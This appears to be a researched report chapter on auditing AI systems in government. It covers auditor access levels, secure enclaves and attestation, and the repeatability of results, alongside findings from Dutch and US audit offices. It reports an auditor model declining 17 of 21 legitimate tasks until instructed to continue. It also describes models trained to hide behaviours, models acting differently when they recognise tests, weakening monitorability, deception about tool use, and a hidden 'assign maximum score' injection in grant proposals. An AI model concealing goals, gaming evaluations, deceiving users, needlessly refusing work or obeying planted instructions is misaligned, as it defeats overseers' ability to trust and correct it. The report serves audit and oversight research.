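Liu and Yang (2026) used a language model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, as the auditor in *Computation, not weight access*. They trained small networks on simulated patients with bleeding around the brain, planted known relationships in some of them, and asked the auditor to describe what each network did. One network had learned from records that missed deaths among female farmers over 65.

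When Astra had only a printout of the weights, it did well on networks with 353 weights but became unreliable at 3,457. With a tool for running calculations, it identified what the researchers had planted in all 39 attempts, including those on the largest networks (38,401 weights). It raised no false alarms in another 21 attempts on networks with nothing planted. It also found the under-recorded group in all six attempts. It did equally well whether the tool gave only predictions or also held the weights.

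The instructions also affected how often Astra declined tasks. Without the tool and under a one-sentence default instruction, it declined 17 of 21 audit and repair tasks, often saying that the question had no unique answer. After the researchers added a paragraph telling it to choose a reasonable interpretation and continue, it declined none of 24.

In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) moved on to real data from a large stroke trial. They planted one flaw in each of 24 models and mixed these with eight clean ones. Astra found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs using only queries. A script written for the purpose found all 24 flaws.

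The researchers also gave Astra the weights of two clean neural networks. Its description then accounted for 95.1% of the variation in the model's predictions, compared with 94.7% without the weights. The researchers did not repeat this on the flawed models, so the comparison does not show whether weights help an auditor find faults. The tool also returned a precise risk score for every query, and a department that released only yes-or-no flags would give an auditor much less information.

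Astra reported 1,089 problems that a program could check, and 60% of them failed the test the researchers had set in advance. Most of the failures described something that was in the model but very small, and 15% of the 1,089 described something the researchers could not find in it at all. The prompt also named the three kinds of flaw to look for, which a real auditor would not know.

Large language models are harder to audit. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of one model to each have a hidden behaviour, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and to avoid admitting it. An AI investigator questioned each version, then made ten guesses about the behaviour. With ordinary chat access, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools, all black-box, raised this to between 52% and 58%.

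White-box tools, which use the model's internals, gave mixed results. On models that had learned their behaviour from documents and received weaker training against confessing, the tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with stronger training against confessing, they lowered it by almost four percentage points. Some tools produced so much noise that the investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, followed false leads. A more capable investigator might make better use of the same tools.

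The label "black-box" is slightly misleading here. The most successful tool removed the chat format and had the model continue raw text, and another supplied the first words of the model's reply. A department's chatbot page would not allow either, so an auditor would need the supplier to provide a less restricted connection, though not the weights.

In an earlier auditing exercise cited by Goyal and colleagues, by contrast, a team with access to a model's weights and training data uncovered the model's hidden objective, while a team limited to queries did not. Because the first team had both, the exercise does not show whether the weights or the data made the difference.

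Internal evidence can also make a report look better supported than it is. *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (Yoo, 2026) tested 600 reports that a small language model wrote about 60 passages of AI policy, using different sets of evidence. When the evidence included readings from inside another model, the reports cited an average of 10.1 pieces of evidence, compared with 3.9 when it included only notes on the passage. But human reviewers rated the reports with internal readings lower for grounding in the passage, at 3.25 out of 5 compared with 4.52 for those with only notes.

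Yoo then attached internal readings from a different case. The reports still cited an average of 9.7 pieces of evidence each, and 39 of the 60 were largely correct about the policy but seriously misused the evidence. The internal readings had little chance to be useful in this task, because the answer was in the passage. Even so, a minister who sees pages of internal measurements in an audit report has reason to ask what each one supports.

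### The case for deep access

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that auditors of the leading AI companies need deep access to information that is not public. Its main concern is "abstraction errors", in which an auditor draws the wrong conclusion about the larger risk from a correct finding about the item examined. The auditor may test a company's best-behaved model and miss a riskier one, or test a configuration that has since changed. The auditor may also find that a model is safe in a chat window and miss that it is unsafe when it can use tools, or find that a company protects its public service well and miss that it protects its stored weights badly.

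They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), each with deeper access than the last:

| Level | Duration and typical access | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions, scores behind outputs, some internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; grey-box access, samples of test logs, interviews, past incidents | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
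| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access to all models, training data, continuous monitoring | Very sophisticated deception, such as compromised monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records across the company, unannounced inspections | Evasion methods unknown to the designers | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026, they considered AAL-4 infeasible. They concede that an AAL-1 engagement would not count as an audit by the standards of some other fields. The levels are a proposal, and nobody has tested whether AAL-2 audits find more than AAL-1 audits. Some of the contributors work for organisations that carry out such assessments, so they have both experience of the problem and an interest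 in the outcome.

The experiments do not refute this case, because they tested only whether access to hidden layers or weights helps an auditor detect a property of one model. Much of what AAL-2 adds is different. The auditor repeats a sample of the company's own tests, reads its decision records, and confirms that the audited model is the one in service. For the letter sorter, these are the checks that would reveal the missing handwritten letters and the move from version 3.2 to version 3.4. They require good records and cooperative staff, but usually not the model's weights.

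An AAL-1 audit could cost more than a small department's entire AI system, so it makes more sense for a government to require one audit of a widely used supplier than for each customer to commission its own. Brundage and colleagues recommend writing audit requirements into public procurement, with stricter ones for uses such as health and defence. An audit of the supplier would not cover each department's instructions, data or staff.

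### Trade secrets, personal data and security

Developers give three main reasons for refusing access. Weights, training data and internal methods may be trade secrets, training data and logs may contain legally protected personal information, and every additional copy or account is another target for theft. Brundage and colleagues add that export controls can prevent foreign nationals from seeing certain material, and that an auditor who works for several companies might carry information between them.

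These concerns are real. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* acknowledges that technical access improves assurance but increases security risks, even when the auditor works for the company. A public body may also have reason for secrecy, because some people would alter their claims to avoid being flagged if they knew exactly which features made the claims model raise a flag.

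Information that is rightly kept from the public may still be suitable to share with an auditor. Companies already share secrets under contract with financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers. Auditors can work on the developer's premises or on monitored devices, and a small "clean team" can see the sensitive material without passing it on. Access can also expire when the engagement ends.

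Restricting an auditor to queries does not remove the risk of leaks. Goyal and colleagues cite research in which outsiders used ordinary queries to reconstruct parts of a model or extract its training data. A supplier could use the same research to argue for tight limits on queries, which would harm a fairness audit far more than withholding access to the model's hidden layers would.

These results indicate that an auditor measuring a fairness gap can give up access to the model's internals in exchange for more queries. That trade does not work if the auditor suspects false responses, at least when the answers are only yes or no and pass through the developer.

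The secrecy objection is therefore most convincing for weights and raw training data, which auditors of ordinary public services seldom need, and much weaker for results on individual cases, version records and the department's own settings. According to *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), an organisation that deploys another company's model typically has grey-box access, which includes logs, instructions and records of an agent's actions. A department that rents a model can usually show an auditor this material without asking for the weights, though its contract may restrict what it shares.

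Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification. This is tougher than INTOSAI's rule, under which missing evidence leads to a qualified opinion or no opinion. Adverse inferences would give suppliers a stronger incentive to cooperate, but an auditor would need to be confident that the refusal was unjustified.

### Secure enclaves

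Auditors can test some confidential systems without either side revealing its secrets. A secure enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, is a protected area of a computer. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory, so neither the operating system nor the cloud company that owns the machine can read it.

For an audit, the developer loads the model into the enclave, and the auditor loads the test questions and scoring program. The enclave runs the program and releases only the results that both sides agreed to share. This keeps the weights hidden from the auditor and the questions hidden from the developer, who therefore cannot train the next version to pass them.

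*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Falcon, Wagh and colleagues, describes a pilot of secure enclaves by OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute. They ran a small test on cloud infrastructure because the method had not yet been shown to be practical. Brundage and colleagues note that the pilot ran on Nvidia H100 chips and used only small systems that were not in production. DSIT cites it as one way to give assurance firms access while protecting privacy.

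OpenMined later announced that its testing software, PySyft, had been used to evaluate a much more advanced model, in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. NIST is working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect developers' intellectual property and the owners of sensitive data, and expects the results to inform voluntary standards. According to ExecutiveGov, a trade publication, this partnership builds on earlier work with the General Services Administration on testing AI for USAi, a generative AI platform for US federal agencies.

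Enclaves suit tests that an auditor can specify in advance. They suit exploration less well, because each unexpected result may lead to a question that the agreed program does not cover, and the two sides must then agree on what further results may leave the enclave. Enclaves also require the supplier's participation, because a department that rents a model and has never had a copy cannot load it into one.

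### Remote attestation in grant evaluation

Remote attestation gives an auditor who cannot look inside an enclave evidence of what ran there. The processor hashes the software and data loaded at the start and signs the hash with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. Someone elsewhere can then compare the signed hash with that of an approved version.

*Attestable Audits* (2025) applies this to safety tests. The model, audit program and test data are loaded into an enclave, and the signed results go to a public registry. Users can then check that the model they are using is the one that passed.

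Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, adapts the idea to a public agency that uses a language model to help score research proposals. The agency wants to hide the model and its scoring rubric, so that applicants write good proposals instead of tailoring them to the software. A rejected applicant wants to know that the agency followed its own procedure. The design works as follows:

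1. The agency publishes a signed "reference manifest", which lists hashes of the approved model, rubric, prompt template and software. The hashes do not reveal the contents.
2. When a proposal arrives, a program records a hash of the original file. It removes hidden text and other invisible material, notes anything suspicious and records a second hash of the cleaned text. Without this step, an applicant could write "assign maximum score" in white letters on a white page.
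3. The enclave starts, and the processor signs a hash of everything loaded into it. The signed statement includes a fresh random number, so that nobody can reuse an old one. A verifier outside the agency compares the hash with the manifest.
4. The model scores the cleaned proposal inside the enclave.
5. The enclave signs a bundle containing the hashes, the time and the scores. The agency stores it in a log in which later changes or deletions are detectable.
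6. A human panel receives the bundle with the original proposal and makes the decision.

If an applicant appeals a year later, an auditor can hash the original file and confirm that the hash matches the bundle. The auditor can also confirm that the approved model and rubric were loaded and that nobody changed the scores afterwards. An auditor with a legal right to see the rubric can check its hash against the manifest, while the applicant learns only that the rubric did not change.

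The same technique would help detect the false responses that Goyal and colleagues' probe could not detect from outputs alone. A signed bundle ties each answer to a hash of the input that produced it. If the department returned the model's answer for another claimant, the hashes would not match, and the auditor could detect the substitution without access to the model's hidden layers.

### What attestation does and does not prove

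According to Bicakci, attestation shows only which software ran on which input, not whether the software was any good.

| Question about one proposal | What attestation can tell an auditor |
|---|---|
| Did the approved model and rubric run? | Yes, if the hardware and the manifest are trustworthy |
| Did anyone alter the scores afterwards? | Yes, because the signature would no longer match |
| Did the cleaning step remove something important? | Only if the auditor repeats the cleaning on the original file |
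| Did the cleaning step catch every hidden instruction? | No |
| Was the score accurate? | No |
| Does the model or rubric favour certain institutions or writing styles? | No |
| Did the panel exercise its own judgement? | No |

A biased model would produce a valid bundle for each biased score, so the agency would still need the accuracy and fairness tests that any other system needs. Attestation can make those tests more useful, because an auditor can confirm that the model that passed them in March is the one that scored a proposal in June.

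The bundles also cover only recorded runs. An agency could score a proposal several times and log only the result it preferred, or score some proposals outside the enclave. As with the mailroom's count of letters, an auditor would need an independent count of proposals, and would have to check whether the system prevents unrecorded runs.

Attestation replaces trust in the agency's computer operators with trust in the chip manufacturer, the enclave's firmware and the service that verifies signatures. Attackers can sometimes infer secrets from an enclave's timing or power use, and Bicakci warns that a hostile state might be able to forge the evidence. For high-stakes decisions, he suggests using hardware from more than one manufacturer. Zero-knowledge proofs, which prove mathematically that a computation was correct without revealing its contents, would avoid this reliance on hardware, but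 they still require far too much computation for routine use with large language models.

Bicakci presents a design but reports no working trial and no measurements of its speed or cost. Its components do exist. Microsoft offers language models inside attested enclaves, and Anthropic has published a technical approach to running them this way. In principle, a supplier could keep its model's weights secret while giving a department that rents the model a signed record of which version answered each query.

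Somebody also has to decide which version is approved. If the agency keeps the reference manifest, it can approve a bad configuration and then prove that it used that configuration. Bicakci would prefer an independent custodian, such as a regulator or a standards body. If a national audit office both stored and approved the entries, it would later be auditing its own decisions.

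## Experiments on whether test results repeat

A signed record can prove which configuration produced an answer, but an auditor also needs to know whether the same configuration would give that answer again, and whether an equally reasonable configuration would give the same answer. Yorke tested both on a task close to ordinary office work, sorting questions to the UK Prime Minister by topic.

### Sorting Prime Minister's Questions

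The Comparative Agendas Project tracks what politicians pay attention to. Its human coders had assigned one of 21 policy topics to each of 9,061 questions asked between 1997 and 2008. Yorke drew 1,200 of these questions and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, assign the topics again.

Her default configuration gave the model a description of each topic, a coding rule and six worked examples, and asked for the answer in a fixed format. Two alternatives removed some of that guidance, and two asked the model to reason before answering. The others added the historical period, added the speaker's party or allowed a free-text answer. A competent team could defend any of the eight. One answer went missing, which left 1,199 questions with a full set of results:

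| Result across the eight configurations | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All chose the human coders' topic | 717 | 59.8% |
| All chose the same topic, but the human coders chose another | 191 | 15.9% |
| Some matched the human coders and some did not | 215 | 17.9% |
| None matched, and they differed from one another | 76 | 6.3% |

Accuracy stayed between 68.2% and 70.3%, but the choice of configuration affected the topic of 291 questions (24.3%), shown in the last two rows.

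Leaving out those questions raises the default configuration's accuracy from 69.6% to 79.0% (717 of 908). The remaining questions are easier and cover a different mix of topics, because half of the questions on public lands are excluded. The higher figure would be fair if the department explained the exclusion and staff sorted the excluded questions themselves.

Disagreement between configurations is a useful warning of errors, but it misses many of them. The default configuration differed from the human coders on about 365 questions. A person who checked the 291 disputed questions would have seen about 174 of those errors, roughly twice as many as in a random selection of the same size. They would have missed the other 191, on which all eight configurations made the same choice. All eight used the same model, so their agreement was not independent confirmation.

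A confidence score did no better at making review dependable. Yorke's rule was to refer any answer that scored below 0.99 to a person. With the default configuration, this rule flagged 36.0% of answers, and the rest were 83.6% accurate. With step-by-step reasoning, it flagged only 0.9%, and the rest were 68.7% accurate, hardly better than the 68.5% for all answers. Part of the difference between the two setups may come from how she extracted the scores.

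When Yorke ran the default configuration five more times without changing anything, pairs of runs differed on an average of 2.78% of labels, or about 33 questions. The alternative configurations differed from the default on between 5.0% and 11.6% of labels.

Whether these changes matter depends on what the department wants to know. The same five topics were the most common under every configuration. But under three of them, international affairs overtook government operations as the largest topic, which never happened in the unchanged repeats. The eight configurations gave 480 labels to the 60 questions about public lands, and 440 of those labels named another topic. A minister could rely on this tool to identify the five most common topics, but not to rank them or to learn how often MPs ask about public lands.

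The experiment covers one task and one model, which was old by late 2026, and some of the human labels may be wrong. Yorke's original 17 configurations included one that used a Claude model and one at a higher temperature, but the surviving data do not cover them. Because she ran the repeats five months after the main comparison, changes to the model may explain some of the gap between 2.78% and the larger figures. This does not affect the table, because all its results come from the April experiment.

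### Why answers vary at temperature zero

All the configurations in the table ran at temperature zero, which should remove randomness so that the same input always produces the same text. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, calculating a probability for every possible next token. At temperature zero, the software picks the most probable one.

In practice, the probabilities can shift slightly between runs. Computers round the numbers they add, so the order of addition can affect the total. In standard computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. The order can change between runs because suppliers process requests from many customers together in batches, and the size of the batch can change how the chips divide up the sums. A claimant's result could therefore depend very slightly on how busy the supplier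 was at the time.

*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, attributes the variation to batching and cites a test by the company Thinking Machines Lab. In that test, a large open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) gave 80 different answers to the same request in 1,000 runs at temperature zero. When the company used software whose calculations do not depend on the batch, all 1,000 answers were identical. A department that runs its own model could use such software, but one that rents a model depends on the supplier to do so. Anthropic warns customers in its documentation that results at temperature zero "will not be fully deterministic".

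Such tiny shifts matter mostly when the leading options have similar probabilities. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured the shifts across several types of chip and batch sizes. They were negligible for tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 but significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. If the letter sorter gives "urgent" a probability of 0.51 and "routine" 0.49, a small shift can reverse the label. In a drafted reply, one changed word becomes part of the input for every later word, so the rest of the text can change too. The paper attributes differences between models' benchmark scores more to the models' underlying probabilities or the length of their answers than to this kind of noise.

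The amount of variation researchers find depends on what they count. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) counted any difference in the text. It reports distinct outputs in roughly 24% of repeated runs for GPT-4o mini and 9% for a small Llama model, both at temperature zero. Altering the prompts raised these figures to 57% and 27%. Many of the differences would not change a label. *AI-Based Measurement of Innovation* (2025) looked at classification, as Yorke did. Over three runs at temperature zero, Mistral Large had a consistency rate of 97.3% on one task and 91.1% on another. In Yorke's five runs, 94.6% of questions kept the same label throughout, so her result seems fairly typical.

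Newer models may give less repeatable results. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation, reports that some reasoning models do not accept temperature zero while their reasoning is switched on. It also cites earlier work in which accuracy varied by a few percentage points between repeated runs. The variation was largest for reasoning models, because an early difference can grow over a long chain of reasoning. A department that replaces GPT-4o with a reasoning model could get answers that are more accurate but vary more, and have no setting to prevent the variation.

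### Equal accuracy, different individuals

Even if software gives the same result every time it is run, several models that are equally accurate at a task can give different answers for the same person. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin, 2026) describes this problem, known as predictive multiplicity. Researchers call such a group of models a Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime.

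Suppose a department trains the claims model twice, changing only the random seed, a number that controls the chance elements of training. Each version gets 60 of 1,000 claims wrong. If they share *s* of those errors, their results differ on 2 × (60 − *s*) claims. That is 0 claims if they share all 60 errors, 40 if they share 40, and 120 if they share none. Accuracy is 94% in every case, so it doesn't show how many claimants would have had a different result from the other version.

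*On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) finds the same problem in medicine, where a random seed can determine a patient's result. Arbitrariness is separate from error, because a flag on a claim may be correct even though an equally good model would not have raised it, and every good model may raise the same mistaken flag.

Some people will always fall near the line, and two human officers might also disagree about them. That is a fair defence of using the model to choose which claims an officer reads first. It is a much weaker defence of using the model to stop payments, because a department could not justify a decision to a claimant or a court by pointing to the choice of seed.

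An auditor can measure the problem for each person. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) sets out several ways to do so. Imagine that the department's model flags a claim, and that six of ten equally accurate alternatives flag it too:

- **Discrepancy** is the share of alternatives that contradict the model in use, here four out of ten.
- **Pairwise disagreement** compares the alternatives with one another. Of their 45 possible pairs, 24 disagree, or 53%.
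- **Prediction range** is the gap between the highest and lowest probabilities that the models assign. If these are 0.70 and 0.35, the range is 0.35.
- **Local discrepancy** repeats the first measure on slightly altered versions of the claim, to see whether the disagreement extends to similar cases.

These measures need a set of alternative models, which an auditor cannot train without suitable data, so the developer is better placed to train them. Haghighat and colleagues also try to reduce the disagreement between models. They correct labels that none of the good models can predict, use validation data to find and fix local biases, and reconcile pairs of models where they conflict. The results can then go into a single model that people can interpret. A department with less time could send claims on which the models disagree to an officer.

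Yorke's experiment is related, but she changed the instructions to one model instead of training several. She cites work by Karolin Frohnapfel and colleagues that connects predictive multiplicity to the accuracy provisions of the EU's AI Act and proposes information that providers could give to deploying bodies. Comparing a few reasonable sets of instructions may be the nearest check the department can run on a rented language model.

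### Changes the department did not make

Updates can produce the same effect over time. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) discusses "churn", the industry's name for changes in individual predictions between models. When churn brings no gain in accuracy, it can disrupt work that relies on the earlier predictions. A new version of the letter sorter might fix 30 old mistakes and introduce 30 new ones. The error rate would be unchanged, but 60 claimants' letters would go into a different pile.

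A department that rents a model under an alias may not know when the model has been updated. There is little direct evidence on how often updates change the results of government tools. The nearest evidence is in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026). They analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases of GPT-5 models between August 2025 and March 2026, and tracked misbehaviour such as deceiving users about the use of tools. Rates of misbehaviour often varied more while one model was in service than between that model and the next.

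Williams and colleagues warn that OpenAI also updated the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model, during these periods. They excluded traffic from the programming interface, which a department would normally use to build a tool and give it the department's own instructions. The department's results might therefore be steadier. Even so, the finding is a good reason not to treat a model's name as proof that its behaviour has stayed the same.

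Their forecasts also show how much the surrounding software affects test results. They had a new model write the next reply to the beginnings of real conversations, and used the results to predict how often the model would misbehave after release. For one fault, the prediction was 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the actual rate was 35.2. Most of that error seems to have come from differences between the simulated environment and the live one. A department that tests a tool on a developer's laptop could make the same kind of mistake.

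To look for unannounced changes, a department can run the same 500 letters every week and compare the labels with those from the first run, without having to decide which labels are right. If 2.78% is the normal rate of disagreement, about 14 labels will differ by chance each week, and 22 or more will differ in fewer than 3% of weeks. An alert set at 22 would go off in about three weeks out of four if a change raised disagreement to 5.0%, the smallest gap between Yorke's default and another configuration. The department would need to measure its own normal rate first, because 2.78% comes from a different task.

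### Models that recognise a test

A test can give the same result every time and still mislead if the model behaves differently outside it. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to distinguish a test from real use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured it in 12 language models in *EvalDetectBench*. They collected 746 records of chats and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model which records came from tests. AUROC, a measure of how well a model separated the two groups, ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 would be guessing. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model scored highest. The question prompted the models to think about testing, so these scores do not show how often they would do so unprompted, or whether they would behave differently as a result.

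The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has seen models bring up, on their own, the possibility that they are being tested. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) draws on tests of advanced models before release and concludes that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected. In 96% of runs of one test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news article about the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading it.

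Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) stresses that recognising a test is different from acting on it, and cites research in which only five of 25 models showed a gap of more than 1% in compliance with requests. It also reports that models are more sensitive to safety tests than to capability tests.

Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared agents' decisions in OpenAI's safety tests with similar decisions in real use in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. All six models did worse in the tests, although a model trying to look safe would be expected to do better there. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for shifted its success rate substantially, in opposite directions for the correct objective and an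 incorrect one. An agent that misunderstands the purpose of a test may therefore look less safe than it is.

A newer model may change its behaviour when told it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a tentative forum post, describes a task designed to tempt models into cheating. Adding one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced the share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut from 34% to 7%. The previous version's share fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a single task, tested over a couple of days, but a drop as large as Fable 5.2's would make a clean result on that task nearly worthless.

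In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that Anthropic's internal measurements linked test awareness to a specific choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43% of audit transcripts. But cheema complains that the company hardly estimates how much, or in which direction, this awareness changed the model's behaviour.

Most of this has little bearing on ordinary government tools. The claims model receives only a row of figures and cannot recognise a test. A language model that sorts letters might in principle recognise one, but not if the test letters are real letters sent through the live system. AISI is mainly concerned with agents that carry out long tasks with some independence. A department should take evaluation awareness much more seriously if it plans to let an agent change records or contact people.

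A model could still recognise some tests of simpler tools as tests. If an assessor adds a mention of a wheelchair to an otherwise identical letter, the result may read like a fairness test, particularly if the claimant is called "Person A". The model might then treat the two letters equally when it would not do so with real ones. Li and colleagues' software can measure how recognisable a set of tests is. Williams and colleagues found that replies to real conversation openings showed about as much evaluation awareness as replies in live traffic, and far less than replies to traditional tests. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, adds that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness the researchers measured.

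### What an evidence package should record

For a tool based on a language model, the package should let an assessor see how far the results depend on the run, the configuration and the test itself. It should include:

- the dated version of the model or, if the supplier offers only an alias, the date and time of every run
- the temperature and other settings, including any that the supplier does not let the department change
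- the number of unchanged repeats and the share of cases whose answer changed
- results from a few other reasonable configurations, with the cases on which they disagreed and those on which they all differed from the reference label
- accuracy with and without any excluded cases
- the method of extracting any confidence score, and the share of cases that the chosen threshold sends to a person
- the conclusions that changed between configurations, such as the order of the largest topics
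- any differences between test inputs and live ones, including wording that could reveal the test

Agents also need a record comparing their behaviour in tests with a sample of their behaviour in use. A conventional classifier that always gives the same output for the same input needs no repeat runs, but its developer should retrain it with several random seeds and report how many people would get a different result.

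Some tools don't justify all this work. A team using AI to explore themes in a public consultation might run it twice and compare the results. A department that can keep only one record should keep the file of individual answers from every run.

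## What audit offices have found in government AI systems

National audit offices and inspectors general have a legal right to most of these records, and several have used it to examine AI in government. They have worked mainly from documents, interviews and tests that the audited bodies ran themselves. As a result, they have learned a good deal about how public bodies manage AI and much less about how often it makes mistakes.

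### Nine algorithms in the Netherlands

Public debate about government algorithms intensified in the Netherlands after judges in The Hague ruled that SyRI, a fraud detection system, breached European law. *Developing an Audit Framework for Algorithms*, by Meijer-van Leijsen, Verhulst and colleagues, describes how the national audit office, the Netherlands Court of Audit, began by asking ministries and agencies for algorithms they used in decisions about citizens and businesses. The office received dozens, most of them fairly simple. Some involved AI, and none carried out policy without human intervention.

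The government had no set of basic requirements for algorithms, so the auditors wrote one with help from officials, academics and other audit bodies. The framework, published in January 2021, covers governance, privacy, ethics, the model and its data, and general IT controls such as access rights and backups. The auditors found the questions about models and data the hardest to write. They then tried the framework on three algorithms in use, ranging from simple decision trees to neural networks for facial recognition, and were able to assess the risks of each. The office concluded in *Understanding algorithms* (2021) that the government had put its own interests, rather than those of private citizens, at the centre of its algorithms.

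*An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) covers nine algorithms from nine organisations, which the office chose using a risk analysis. According to its press release, *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022), one helped to send traffic fines to the right address and another checked whether foreign nationals had already registered in the country. Others partly automated decisions.

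Two members of the office's staff, van Noordt and Meijer-van Leijsen, in *Experiences on Auditing Algorithms and Artificial Intelligence in the Dutch Government*, explain how the auditors reach an opinion:

1. They rate each control in the framework as effective, partly effective or ineffective, using documents from the audited body and interviews.
2. They rate the remaining risk as low, medium or high. An ineffective control means a high risk, unless the context or other safeguards justify a lower rating.
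3. They decide whether the use of the algorithm complies with the framework.
4. If it does not, they decide whether to record a "shortcoming" or only a "consideration" for the minister.

Three of the nine algorithms met all the basic requirements. The other six exposed the government to risks that included poor control over performance and effects, bias, data leaks and unauthorised access. Because these findings concern risk, the auditors did not need to identify anyone who had been harmed. Under this method, an agency that never tested for bias can fail even if its algorithm treats everyone equally. Auditors could also pass an agency with a complete file whose algorithm makes a kind of mistake that nobody has looked for.

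Agencies that did not monitor their algorithms' performance usually could not show that they had controlled the models' risks. Outsourcing could make this worse, but the auditors still held the public body responsible. Developers often worked in isolation, so lawyers and managers did not hear about modelling choices in a form they could act on. The auditors also found no standard way of dealing with bias or choosing a model, which must make it harder to tell an agency that its choice was wrong.

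Since 2022, the office has included AI in its annual audits. It found one organisation trying to finish more than fifty privacy assessments with a small team. In 2024 it counted AI systems across central government. DutchNews.nl (2024) reports that 70 departments and agencies were using AI, and that 82 of the systems had regulatory or compliance roles. Most government systems fell into the "minimal risk" class, though the auditors warned that such systems could still threaten privacy. The count covers far more systems than the 2022 audit did, but it is not an assessment of any individual system.

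### Responsible AI in the US Department of Defense

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) is the national audit office of the United States and reports to Congress. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, examines "Responsible AI", the Department of Defense's approach to making its AI safe and trustworthy. A Senate report had called for a review of how the department implements and oversees its Responsible AI guidance.

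GAO's auditors drew on the department's strategies and directives, what officials told them, and a selection of AI uses, including automatic target recognition and agentic AI. Officials said the department had reported 378 uses as of February 2026.

A Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer writes the guidance, and the military services and defence agencies carry it out. A 2022 plan divides the work into 64 "lines of effort". GAO acknowledged that the officer had supported this work since 2022, but found problems with collaboration and staffing. It recommended that the officer address the staffing needs. It also recommended defining members' roles in the department's responsible AI forum and how often the forum meets.

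A meeting schedule matters when dozens of tasks are spread across a department this large. One service may never learn of a fault that another has found in a model they both use unless someone is responsible for passing it on. In August 2025, the department had also moved the chief officer from a post reporting directly to the deputy secretary to one under an under secretary. Five months later, a new strategy required the whole department to adopt AI faster.

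GAO answered the Senate's question about guidance and oversight. None of its key takeaways concerns how often a target recognition system picks out the wrong object. GAO also recommended that Congress consider directing the department to implement GAO's earlier recommendations on similar AI issues, which implies that the department had not already acted on them.

### AI at the Internal Revenue Service

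GAO and the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) both audit the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US federal tax agency. TIGTA, the agency's own inspector general, published its latest report on IRS AI on 28 September 2026. According to *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (Bracken, 2026), the inspectors interviewed programme managers and data scientists and compared their answers with the documents in the agency's AI impact assessments.

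Staff at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had been checking the quality of their data, according to interviews. But of five cases, only one had documents describing the testing procedures, and the other four had no testing documents. Managers in the research unit that oversees the IRS's AI inventory agreed that better records would probably improve decisions about risk. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) found that they had not made it a priority to document or standardise the checks.

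The inspectors warned that without written procedures, poor data could lead to inaccurate or biased results, but they did not find that the data were bad. Five cases are also too few to show much about the rest of the agency. If they were a random sample from a large group, the 95% confidence interval for the share of cases without testing documents would run from about 38% to 96%. Inspectors can recommend written procedures without knowing the precise share, but the sample does not support quoting "80%" as a fact about all the agency's AI.

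The IRS agreed to standardise its data checks and record the results, and its managers said they had already done so. TIGTA also told the agency to follow the White House budget office's rules for high-impact AI. The agency promised that by November 2026 it would complete impact assessments for the high-impact systems it already used. The deadline for documenting compliance with the rules had passed on 3 April. Cohn (2026), in *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved*, reports that the agency has hundreds of AI uses, some of which have not yet had a risk assessment.

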